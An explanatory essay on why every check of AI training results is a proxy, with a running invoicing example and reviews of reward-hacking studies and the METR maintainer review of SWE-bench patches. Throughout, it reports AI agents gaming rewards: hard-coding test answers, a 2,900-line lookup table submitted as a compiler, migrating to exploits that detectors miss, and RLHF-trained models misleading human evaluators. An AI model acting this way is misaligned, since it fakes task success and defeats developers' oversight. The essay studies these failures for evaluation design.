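# Checking AI training results when every check is itself a proxy

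## Why an independent outcome check is still a proxy

An outcome check measures an AI model's results to judge what training did, and developers keep it out of the training reward. Such checks matter most in reinforcement learning, where a program scores a model's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. That score is the *training reward*. It stands in for something the developers want but cannot score directly, and models often find ways to raise the score without providing what the developers want. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they call each way of doing it an exploit or a hack. Outcome checks range from tests the model never sees, to stronger scoring models and panels of experts, to what happens when people use the results.

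Suppose a company trains a coding agent (a language model that reads, edits and runs software) to fix user-reported bugs. One user writes that an invoicing program gets the total wrong whenever a discount applies. The agent is given the complaint, the code and a few tests, each of which runs the program on an invoice and compares the total with the right answer. The reward is the share of these visible tests that pass. Some weeks into training, an engineer notices that the agent has stopped fixing bugs. Instead, it copies the right totals from the tests and writes code that returns them for the matching invoices. This is called hard-coding. The company builds a detector for copied answers and subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the detector fires. The reward drops, then climbs back to its earlier level as training continues.

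### What the recovered reward leaves open

The company hopes that the agent has learned the intended behaviour and now repairs the discount calculation. But the agent may instead have switched from the penalised exploit to one that the detector does not cover, which is called *exploit migration*. For example, it might have written a formula that fits only the discounts in the tests, or changed a setting so that the test program skips the failing case.

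Let v be the share of visible tests that pass, let d be 1 when the detector fires and 0 otherwise, and let λ be the size of the penalty. The reward is then r = v − λd. A real repair and an exploit outside the detector's range both give v = 1 and d = 0, so both earn r = 1. Learning and migration would lead to different results on invoices that no visible test contains, but the formula has no term for those results. The odds of learning against migration after the recovery equal the odds beforehand multiplied by P(recovery | learned) / P(recovery | migrated). If the agent is capable of either, that ratio is near one and the odds hardly change. The speed of the recovery might shift them a little, since a sudden jump on bugs that the agent could never repair before looks more like a new exploit. But to interpret the speed that way, the company would have to know how fast each process usually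 runs, and it cannot learn that from the reward. The blog essay *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) likewise says that verifiers in general cannot distinguish an honestly derived answer from a stolen one.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated exploit migration in the laboratory in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given integers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each integer once. The model returned both its solution and the test function that would judge it, so it could cheat by substituting a test that always passes, deleting the rule about using each integer once, or swapping in an easier puzzle. A detector caught every always-passing test and nothing else. Without a penalty for detected cheating, the model came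 to use always-passing tests on most attempts. With the penalty, it stopped using them entirely and instead deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made no qualitative difference.

Ward and colleagues also worked out which model a developer would choose with the information they would have. They scored each candidate by its reward minus twice its rate of detectable hacks. Excluding the paper's new training method, the highest-scoring model was a penalised one that cheated on 28% of attempts. On a separate set of programming problems, the penalised models hard-coded visible answers about 29% of the time, compared with 9% for the model they started from, though results varied widely across the three training runs.

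Migration is not inevitable. In *Countdown-Code*, the paper that introduced this version of the puzzle, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) penalised a model whenever it passed its own test without solving the original problem, which covers every exploit. Cheating fell below 20% of attempts, and the rate of real solutions recovered and kept rising. The detector's coverage is the obvious candidate to explain why the two experiments had different results, though the teams also trained different models. The invoicing company does not know its detector's coverage because it has no complete list of exploits. If it had one, it would have little doubt about the reward.

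Continuing to patch loopholes as they are found doesn't help much either. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulated how societies close loopholes, adding patches over 100 iterations of training in five environments. Scores peaked early while the number of loopholes kept growing to the end, because many patches addressed the visible wording of the reward without changing the mechanism of the exploit.

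### Checks outside the reward

To tell learning from migration, the company needs a measurement that would differ between the two. It can write a second batch of invoices, hide them from the agent, and leave the results out of the reward.

Hidden tests can expose failures that visible tests miss. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents large programming tasks with one visible and one hidden set of tests. The hidden tests combined features that the visible tests exercised separately. When asked for a C compiler, OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and submitted the table. The table scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but the search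 procedure selected by visible score and passed it over. Zhao and colleagues caution that the hidden set is also finite, so a small gap between the two scores does not prove that a program is correct.

That caution applies to every outcome check. The *target* is what the experiment has to establish, in this case that the agent fixes the bug as the user wanted. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the target that can diverge from it. The visible tests and the hidden invoices are both proxies. The philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* models the most common kind of proxy as a function of only k of the n features that determine true value. The user with the discount problem wants correct totals on every invoice, an undamaged tax report and code that the next engineer can follow. The hidden invoices measure only the totals, and only for the invoices somebody thought of. Another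 kind of proxy measures something different that usually moves with the target, such as the number of complaints the company gets in the month after a release.

Either kind of proxy can get worse under training. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) defines reward hacking in terms of a correlation between proxy and true reward that breaks down under optimisation. Keeping a check out of the reward shields it from direct optimisation pressure, but the check still leaves some features unmeasured, so even an independent check remains a proxy.

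The company could also ask a stronger model to review each patch, pay three senior engineers to do so, or ship the repair and see whether the user's accounts are correct. The checks form a *ladder*, ordered by cost and roughly by closeness to the target, and each check is a *rung*. A check's *fidelity* is how closely its verdicts follow the target, and it is defined only for a stated kind of error and a stated population of outputs. A *false acceptance* occurs when the hidden invoices pass a patch that gets the totals right but corrupts the tax report. A *false rejection* occurs when they fail a good patch, for example because the expected total in one test contains a rounding mistake. Suppose 80 of 100 patches do what users wanted and 20 do not. If the hidden invoices pass 5 of the 20 bad patches, their false acceptance rate is 25%, and if they fail 4 of the 80 good ones, their false rejection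 rate is 5%. Neither rate necessarily holds for another agent that makes different mistakes.

Real test suites accept some bad solutions and reject some good ones. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, a benchmark of software repairs, had tests that a wrong patch could pass. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) held back 30% of the test cases for a set of programming problems, up to ten per problem. Three submissions from Anthropic's Claude Code still passed every test with a shortcut that did not solve the problem in general. A few honest submissions failed exactly one hidden test. Rejecting a program that misses an unusual case is an error only if the target is an honest attempt rather than a working program.

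Nine problems produced clearer false rejections because their tests contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several valid answers. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine problems, compared with one of the other 145. Some of the nine had arbitrary expected outputs, so an agent could hardly pass them without cheating.

### The regress

Calculating the error rates of 25% and 5% requires knowing which 80 patches are good. The company does not know, and its attempts to find out are open to the following objection.

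1. The conclusion that the agent learned to fix bugs as users wanted rests on the verdicts of some outcome check.
2. That check can err, by false acceptance or by false rejection.
3. The company can learn how often the check errs only by comparing its verdicts with those of another check.
4. The other check can err too, possibly on the same patches.
5. No available check is the target itself.

Every error rate the company can quote is the rate at which one check disagrees with another, and the second check's error rate can only be measured in the same way. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) credits Roman Yampolskiy with identifying this "verifier regress" in 2017.

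*EvilGenie* is a practical example of premise 3. Gabor and colleagues used language models as judges to find errors in their hidden tests, and used human reviewers to find errors in the judges' verdicts. The reviewers examined 27 flagged problems. They could not read every submission that the judge had cleared, so they spot-checked some and assumed that the rest were honest. The finding that the judge missed almost nothing therefore depends partly on the judge's own verdicts. On the problems with faulty tests, reviewers marked some of the judge's verdicts wrong but conceded that most of them were arguable.

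One way around premise 3 is to plant errors deliberately. If an engineer breaks a patch on purpose, a second check seems unnecessary to know that the patch is bad. This is worth doing and works for the kinds of fault that somebody thinks to plant, but it is less reliable when a model plants them. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, an attacking model had to write wrong patches that would pass the tests. Of the 91 passing "exploits" it wrote without seeing the official solution, 28 were the same as that solution. Counting all 91 as wrong patches would have overstated the tests' false acceptances by 28.

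*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) provides evidence for premise 4. It tried to decide which requirements of the EU AI Act a program could check mechanically. It generated a check for each requirement and admitted the requirement only if the check agreed often enough with a reference judge. When full agreement was required, the procedure admitted 43 of 173 requirements with 79.1% precision, which the paper attributes to the make-up of the set rather than to the procedure's ability to select the right requirements. The reference judge came from the same population of models as the panel being examined, so it shared the panel's blind spots. Checks that agreed with the judge reproduced those blind spots, and a stricter threshold only made the checks match the judge more closely.

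Human labels are also only a proxy for the correct answer. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) examined entity linking, the task of matching names in a text to entries in a knowledge base. Later verification often confirmed a smaller share of the "ground truth" labels than of the answers from models that had been scored against them.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the developers of the Qwen models, states premise 5 directly for coding agents, holding that every verifier is a proxy for human intent. Neth notes that combining several proxies does not fully escape the problem, since all of them may omit a feature that nobody can measure.

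The argument holds even if the ladder is finite. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) represents each evaluator by the distinctions it can draw, so a sharper evaluator separates cases that a blunter one lumps together. With finitely many cases, there is a sharpest possible evaluator a finite number of steps up, but no evaluator below it can certify that a given evaluator is the sharpest. A blunter evaluator can learn at most that a sharper one treats two cases differently, not whether it treats them correctly. Similarly, the invoice tests may show that the senior engineers distinguish between patches with identical scores, but not whether the engineers are right to do so.

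The premises rule out reading "this check errs 5% of the time" as a plain fact about the check and the target. They don't imply that all checks are equally poor, or that the engineers add nothing to the tests. Philosophers have several replies to regresses of this form, which they know from the theory of knowledge.

### Games and proofs

For some targets, the check does not seem to be a proxy. In Countdown with the numbers 44, 19 and 35 and the target 98, the sum of the three is a solution, and a few lines of code can confirm it. Khalifa and colleagues chose the puzzle because its true reward is exact and easy to compute. If the target is "reach 98 by the rules", premise 5 is false, because the check and the target coincide. The same is true of a board game's score if all anyone wants is a winning program.

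Somebody still has to write the rules for an independent outcome check. The test function in Ward and colleagues' sample prompt accepts any expression that uses the right numbers, gives the right value, and contains only digits, brackets, dots and the four arithmetic signs. The rules in the prompt list only the four basic operations, so a puzzle with the numbers 7 and 2 and the target 3 has no solution. Yet the function would accept 7//2, because a double slash in the programming language Python means division with the remainder thrown away.

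A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, gives a stronger guarantee. Suppose the company states a theorem that the program's total equals the sum of the prices minus the discount for every possible invoice, and the agent supplies a proof that the checker accepts. If the checker is sound and the agent could not have altered the theorem, testing the program on hidden invoices would add nothing to what the company knows about that theorem. But the user's tax office may require tax on the price before the discount, in which case the program provably computes the wrong total. A solution can satisfy a specification that is itself wrong, which *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) counts among the basic limits of formal verification.

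The regress therefore stops only for the question of whether a result meets the formal definition. No proof checker can establish that the definition matches what its writer meant, so the company has to rely again on engineers, users and experience, which are also proxies. Khalifa and colleagues met the same difficulty when they moved from the puzzle to ordinary programming problems. To count cheating there, they needed a language model as judge, and to trust the judge they compared it with human annotators. The agreement ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

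Very little of what people want from a coding agent can be stated as a fixed theorem. The invoicing company therefore has to decide how many checks it needs before it acts on the belief that its agent repairs bugs, and how much confidence a series of checks can give it when no check is final.

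## Stating what is to be shown and choosing the checks

The company wants to know whether its agent learned to fix bugs. That question is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which version of the agent, whose bugs or what counts as fixed. Two engineers could interpret it differently, test honestly and reach opposite conclusions. So the company should write down a specific claim before comparing checks.

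Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes an evaluation by five fields, which work equally well for writing a target. The company might fill them in like this:

- Object: the March version of the agent, trained with the penalty for copied answers, working alone.
- Population: all bug reports that customers file about the invoicing program.
- Conditions: the agent gets the complaint, the code and the visible tests, and has no internet access.
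- Outcome: the reported fault is gone, and nothing else the customer relies on has changed.
- Period: April to June.

The object needs particular care because a result for an agent working alone need not hold for one whose patches an engineer tidies before release. The claim is also about what training changed, so the company has to run each check on the agent from before the penalty too, using the same bugs. A success rate of 80% is little evidence of a change if the earlier agent also had 80%.

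The company should also choose a pass mark before anyone sees results. Reynolds gives the invented example of a law firm that tests an AI research assistant on 200 requests of each type. The firm will tolerate serious defects in at most 3% of memos after its lawyers have reviewed them. It treats the claim as supported only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the defect rate is below 3% and no memo contains a citation that leads nowhere. One defect in 200 gives an upper bound of 2.35%, which is low enough. Two defects give 3.11%, which leaves the claim unresolved. Eighteen defects give a lower bound of 5.90%, so the firm rejects the claim. By the same arithmetic, the company would need to judge at least 99 patches to bring the upper bound under 3%, even if it found no defects, so the pass mark affects which checks are practical.

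### Five candidate checks

The table below covers the checks from the running example and adds a *gold reward model*, a strong scorer whose scores are treated as the truth. In research on reward hacking, experimenters sometimes train one and let the training algorithm optimise only a weaker scorer. The company could build a gold reward model from its engineers' past ratings of patches. The costs in the table are rough guesses for this invented company.

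| Check | What it measures | What it leaves out | Cost and delay | Noise | Can training influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Totals on hidden invoices | Tax reports, readability, invoices nobody thought of | Cents per patch once written; minutes | Low | Indirectly, if the hidden invoices resemble the visible ones or leak |
| Model judge | Whether a strong language model finds the patch correct | Faults that appear only when the program runs, unless the judge runs it | Up to a few dollars; minutes | Verdicts vary between runs | Yes, if the agent learns a style that judges favour |
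| Gold reward model | The rating that engineers would probably give | Anything the past raters overlooked | Thousands of ratings first, then almost nothing; seconds | Low, but with systematic errors | Indirectly, if the training reward learned from the same ratings |
| Expert panel | Whether three senior engineers would accept the patch | The customer's own data and habits | Hundreds of dollars; days | Engineers disagree | Yes, if the reward favours whatever persuades reviewers |
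| Field result | Whether the customer's accounts are right afterwards | Harm that nobody notices or reports | Risk to customers; weeks or months | High, since other things change too | Yes, if user approval feeds the reward, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025 |

No entry in the last column is a plain "no", because training shapes the patches that every check has to judge.

### Three dimensions and four verifiers

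*The Verification Horizon* rates checks on scalability, faithfulness and robustness. A check is scalable if it can cheaply supply as many verdicts as training needs, faithful to the degree that it reflects the user's intent, and robust if its verdicts stay reliable on unusual inputs and under pressure from an improving model. The Qwen team argues that most checks have only two of these properties. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of the intent. Language-model judges are scalable and faithful, but models learn to exploit them. Expert review is faithful and robust but too expensive to scale.

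The team built four verifiers for different kinds of work. It used test suites to check repairs to existing code. It checked web pages with a model judge that had a checklist, and then with a version that operates the page in a live browser, because models had learned to get higher scores from the static judge by writing ever longer code. It judged everyday programming by how the company's engineers reacted to a coding assistant. For whole programs written from a specification, it used an agent that inspects and tests the result.

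Two of these verifiers depend on other checks that are easier to run. A language model read 125,528 work sessions and labelled each reply from an engineer as positive, negative or neutral, so the "user" signal includes that model's mistakes. The signal was also sparse, since 76.6% of replies were neutral and 3.5% were positive, excluding the opening requests. The team built the inspecting agent because no fixed test suite could cover such open-ended programs, but they chose the agent's instructions by comparing the agent's scores with those from the original test suites.

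The paper's best-known result concerns code repair, where some agents passed the tests by finding the original fix instead of working it out. The team added a monitor that searches the record of each attempt for such shortcuts and lowers the reward when it finds one. Averaged over three benchmarks, an agent trained without the monitor produced "hacked" solutions in 28.57% of attempts, compared with 0.56% for an agent trained with it.

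The monitor itself measured that fall. *The Verification Horizon* counts a solution as hacked when it passes the tests and triggers the monitor, and training had penalised the second agent for triggering the monitor. The figures therefore show that the agent mostly stopped doing what the monitor detects, but not whether it learned to solve the tasks without exploits or switched to exploits the monitor misses.

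The paper also reports that clean solutions, which passed without triggering the monitor, rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Adding the hacked solutions gives total pass rates of 68.79% without the monitor and 61.09% with it. If the agent had replaced every known shortcut with an unknown one, the total would probably have stayed about the same, so the monitor seems to have removed some false successes. But the 20 extra points of clean solutions could still be repairs, undetected shortcuts or a mixture.

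The team also kept updating the monitor by having an agent read samples of recent attempts and add any new shortcuts to the list. This makes widespread migration less likely, although each newly found shortcut also became part of the penalty. Engineers could get a more independent measurement by reading a sample of the clean solutions. Rerunning the agent without network access would also help, and the team did this in its separate experiment on whole programs.

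### Why cost and fidelity do not give one order

A more expensive check on the ladder is often no closer to the target than a cheaper one. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a preprint by Gurram that measured the chance-corrected agreement of automatic graders with human annotators. An ensemble of three language models scored 0.432, while a single small model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.567. The two humans agreed with each other at 0.835.

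The ranking of evaluators can also depend on what they are used for. When the Qwen team compared evaluators for whole programs, Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best of several candidates 67.3% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 54.5%. But when the team used them to discard weak programs, the ones DeepSeek kept scored slightly higher on the tests than the ones Qwen kept, averaging 0.611 against 0.595.

In an older experiment, paid human reviewers' judgments matched an answer key poorly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward that imitates human ratings. One small model answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. The reviewers judged outputs from before and after training without knowing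 which were which.

For the stories, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments, up to $9 for a program. Wen and colleagues compared the judgments with an answer key. For the stories, the key came from three to five people working without a time limit, and for the programs it was a suite averaging 34 tests.

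| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | False acceptance before training | False acceptance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preference model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, model of judgments on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness, as measured by the answer key, barely improved. For the general preference model, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a fall of 1.8 points. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the two rates are for the same set of questions.

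The students' verdicts on programs had a correlation of 0.59 with results on the two easiest tests, which supplied the training reward, but only 0.49 with results on the full suite. In a pilot study, students had typically checked a program by writing two or three simple tests of their own. The student panel was not part of the reward and cost far more than running stored tests, but it had much the same weakness as the reward.

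Later work casts doubt on the cause of the increase. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reran part of the story experiment. It found that the code cut the stories so short during training that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model did not receive the stories, so the trained model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. With full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When the team kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

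The critics tested this for only one of the two story rewards, explored the programming task only briefly and did not repeat the human study. Wen's team had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check long texts. They replied in the forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that leaving out text in this way is common in practice. A related study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), also found that RLHF increased both evaluators' satisfaction and several kinds of misleading language, but it did not replicate the original experiment.

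The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such large effects, but it does not invalidate the false acceptance rates, because the human evaluators did have the stories. Those rates are a reason for caution when choosing checks, since evaluators with the same time and pay accepted wrong answers much more often from one version of a model than from another.

It also helps to choose checks that differ in kind. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same scoring format, agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. Similarly, two judges that read a patch without running it may agree because they miss the same faults. Testing the patch on hidden invoices and having an engineer read it are a better pair,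 since the test runs the code and the engineer can notice a damaged tax report.

### Whether neighbouring checks join

The company may want to argue that the patches pass the tests, so experts accept them, so users benefit. Suppose it has a study for each step. In the first, engineers accepted 90% of the patches that passed the hidden tests. In the second, 95% of the patches that engineers accepted led to no further complaint.

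Reynolds argues that two warranted inferences need not make a warranted chain, and calls this the non-composition principle. In symbols:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here Warr(C) means that the evidence for inference C is good enough for the intended use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means making inference C₁ and then C₂. The company checks whether the first study ends where the second starts by comparing the two points field by field.

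| Field | "Experts accept" in the first study | "Experts accept" in the second study |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The agent's patches exactly as written | Patches that an engineer had tidied |
| Population | Bugs with a failing invoice to reproduce them | All bugs that customers reported |
| Conditions | Ten minutes to read the code | Time to run the program and call the customer |
| Outcome | "Would accept" on a form | Released to customers |
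| Period | This March | Last autumn, with an earlier agent |

The two studies use the same phrase but differ in every field. The company needs either separate evidence for each difference or a new study in which the fields match. For example, to link test results to expert judgment, it could ask the program's maintainers to review unedited patches that had passed the tests.

Reynolds describes a case in which sellers of legal research software advertised their tools as free of hallucination because the tools retrieved text from trusted databases. When Magesh and colleagues tested two of the leading products, both hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The sellers had inferred what the tools would say from how they were built, without observing their answers.

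A chain can fail even when all five fields match. Let T stand for the test result, E for the experts' verdict and U for whether the user benefits. The chance that a user benefits from a patch with a given test result is

P(U | T) = Σₑ P(U | E = e, T) × P(E = e | T),

where the sum runs over the experts' possible verdicts. The second study supplies P(U | E), the chance of benefit given the verdict alone. The company can substitute that figure if the test result says nothing more about benefit once the verdict is known.

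Suppose 100 patches pass the hidden tests and 100 fail. Engineers accept 90 of the first group and 60 of the second, and only accepted patches reach users. Of the 150 accepted patches, 120 help, which is 80%. Multiplying the two rates predicts that 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% of the test-passing patches will help. But suppose the engineers give passing patches little scrutiny and examine the others by hand. Then perhaps only 63 of the 90 accepted passing patches help, compared with 57 of the 60 accepted failing ones. In that case, only 63% of the test-passing patches help, even though the studies of acceptance and helpfulness covered the same patches, engineers and users, and neither made an arithmetic error.

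The company could skip the chain and follow a sample of the agent's patches to see whether users benefit. Reynolds calls this "replacement". It can support the claim about users without relying on any claim about tests or experts. For the same reason, a good field result does not validate the hidden tests, so the company still could not rely on them for the next version of the agent.

### Multiplying validity losses

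One shortcut is to estimate the share of "valid signal" that each stage of an evaluation keeps, then multiply the shares. Caban does this for agent benchmarks with three stages: generating tasks, simulating users and judging results. If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the signal, the evaluation keeps at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42 of it. The calculation shows that good agreement among judges cannot make up for wrong tasks, but the number itself is much harder to defend.

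The first of the three factors is one minus a distance between two distributions of tasks. The second is a correlation-like measure of agreement between results with simulated and real users. The third is the chance-corrected agreement between graders. None of them is the share of verdicts that are right. Suppose two graders agree on 90 of 100 patches. Their chance-corrected agreement is 0.80 if each passes half the patches, but 0.44 if each passes 90. With the other two factors unchanged, the product drops from 0.45 to 0.25, although the graders disagree just as often.

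Even if each factor were the probability that a stage handles a patch correctly, multiplying them would assume that the stages fail independently. All three stages would handle 70% of patches correctly if their failures overlapped as much as possible, and 25% if the failures never overlapped, so the product of 42% is not a ceiling. Caban states the independence assumption, calls the formula a heuristic rather than a theorem, and warns that shared bias could make the true value lower, but overlapping failures could also make it higher. The third factor has no measured value for any of the five benchmark set-ups in the paper.

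Reynolds recommends keeping a separate entry for each link and marking it supported, defeated or unresolved, with the evidence beside it. The company's links from tests to experts and from experts to users would both start as unresolved. To resolve either link, the company has to put the same patches through the two checks it connects and count the patches on which the verdicts differ.

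## Comparing a cheap check with a more expensive one

To learn how often its hidden tests mislead it, the company can run them on a batch of the agent's patches and have the senior engineers judge the same patches. Each patch then falls into one of four groups. Suppose 200 patches give these counts:

| | Engineers accept | Engineers reject |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 90 | 30 |
| Tests fail | 10 | 70 |

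If we assume for now that the engineers are always right, the 30 patches in the top right are false acceptances by the tests, and the 10 in the bottom left are false rejections. The tests passed 30 of the 100 patches that the engineers rejected, so the false acceptance rate is 30%. They failed 10 of the 100 patches that the engineers accepted, so the false rejection rate is 10%.

The company may care more about what share of the passing patches are bad, which is 30 of 120, or 25%. Unlike the false acceptance rate, this share also depends on how good the agent is. If 180 of the 200 patches were good, tests with the same error rates would pass 162 of the good patches and 6 of the 20 bad ones. Only 6 of the 168 passing patches, or 3.6%, would then be bad.

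Comparing only the overall pass rates hides much of the disagreement. The tests pass 60% of the patches and the engineers accept 50%, a gap of 10 points, but the checks disagree on 40 patches, or 20%. The gap equals the false acceptances minus the false rejections, divided by the number of patches, so it would be zero if there were 30 of each.

The engineers should judge the same patches that the tests ran on, without knowing which agent wrote a patch or whether it passed. The batch has to include patches that failed, because otherwise the bottom row stays empty and the company learns nothing about false rejections. A random sample from each row is enough if the company weights the results by the size of the row.

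The engineers make mistakes too. The company can estimate how often they reject good work by mixing in *known-good controls*, such as repairs by its own staff that have run for a year without complaint. If the engineers reject 8 of 40 controls, they wrongly reject about 20% of good work, and some of the 30 apparent false acceptances may be good patches. The company also needs patches with planted faults to measure how often the engineers accept bad work.

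Let m be the share of patches that the engineers accept, g the rate at which they accept good patches, and w the rate at which they accept bad ones. If s is the true share of good patches, then m = sg + (1 − s)w, which gives

s = (m − w) / (g − w).

If engineers accept 50% of all patches (m = 0.50), 80% of good patches (g = 0.80) and no bad ones (w = 0), the true share of good patches is 62.5% rather than 50%. If they also accept 10% of bad patches, the true share is 57%.

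### Maintainers and the SWE-bench tests

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published such a comparison for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark has 500 issues (bug reports and requests) from open-source Python projects, and it scores an agent's patch by running tests that came with the original human fix. The more expensive check was review by maintainers, who decide whether to merge a patch into a project's code.

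Four active maintainers took part, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for issues in those projects. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how far it had progressed towards something they could merge.

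The maintainers accepted only 32 of the 47 human patches (68%). METR treated the rejections as noise and divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. The average test score was 34.9 percentage points above the merge rate before this adjustment and 24.2 points above it afterward.

These two gaps are enough to recover the averages behind them. If M is the unadjusted merge rate, then M/0.68 − M = 10.7 points, so M is about 23% and the average test score about 58%. Out of every 100 attempts, the counts are roughly:

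| | Maintainers accept | Maintainers reject |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 23 | 35 |
| Tests fail | 0 (assumed) | 42 (assumed) |

The bottom row is an assumption because the main analysis counts every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. In the top row, maintainers accepted about 39% of the passing patches, or 58% after the adjustment. METR says that roughly half of passing patches would not be merged even after adjustment, though by these averages the figure is nearer 42%.

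The choice of check also greatly affects other measures. METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes successfully half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. The estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

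### Why the maintainers rejected patches

The maintainers classified each rejection by its main reason, which was poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to fix the issue. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional errors in its passing patches. With Claude 4 Opus, many outright test failures were replaced by patches whose only fault was code quality. GPT-5 was weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

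The maintainers' reasons matter because a rejection counts against the tests only if the patch misses the target. The invoicing company's target is that the reported fault is gone and nothing else the customer relies on has changed. A clumsy patch can meet that target and still be rejected by the maintainers. If the company used their verdicts unchanged, it would count that patch as a false acceptance and make its tests look worse than they are. It should count only functional errors and damage to other code, or add readability to the target.

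Quality was also the main obstacle in an earlier comparison by METR (2025), which covered 18 tasks from two large projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but was not ready to use because it lacked tests, was poorly formatted or had general quality problems. METR's own staff reviewed the code. The tasks were also much larger, with human patches averaging over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample.

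### Weak evidence of a widening gap

If tests became less reliable as agents improved, the company would have to repeat its comparison for each new agent. The maintainer study gives only weak evidence that this happens. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the merge rate rose faster than the test score.

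Dividing by 0.68 also makes the merge rate appear to rise about 1.5 times as fast. Without this adjustment, the difference is 15.5 points a year with a standard error of 4.6, which looks like much firmer evidence. The forum post *Are LLMs not getting better?* questions the upward slope that METR draws through the merge rates, and five models are too few to settle the question.

METR lists other limits. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review, so better prompting and a chance to revise might remove many of the faults. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. The maintainers also worked without the automatic tests and style checks they normally use. These limits make it harder to infer from the merge rates how agents perform in ordinary use, but they don't undermine the comparison between tests and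 reviewers on these patches.

### Testing the adjustment

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, so g in the formula above is 0.68 for both. It also assumes that w is zero. The study did not measure g directly for AI patches, because nobody knew beforehand which ones were good. The table shows how the result changes with other values of g, keeping w at zero.

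| Share of good AI patches that maintainers accept | Estimated share of attempts that are good | Excess of test score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no adjustment) | 23% | 35 points |
| 80% | 28% | 29 points |
| 68% (METR's assumption) | 33% | 24 points |
| 50% | 46% | 12 points |
| 40% | 57% | 1 point |

The gap would disappear only if maintainers rejected about 60% of good AI patches, nearly twice the 32% they rejected among human patches. That seems unlikely, but a smaller difference in rejection rates is plausible. AI code often has a recognisable style, and a maintainer who dislikes it may reject sound work. Maintainers may also have recognised some human patches, since these were already part of their projects. Either effect would make the true gap smaller than 24 points.

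Other features of the study would make it understate the true gap. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader, and asked them to ignore missing tests. Both could lead them to accept patches they would otherwise have rejected. If they accepted 10% of the bad patches that passed the grader, the gap would be about 28 points.

The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. A 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 54% to 80%, which by the same arithmetic puts the gap between 15 and 29 points. METR states that its error bars exclude this uncertainty. The controls also count as good only because earlier maintainers had merged them, so the 68% measures how often maintainers agree with past decisions, not how often they are right.

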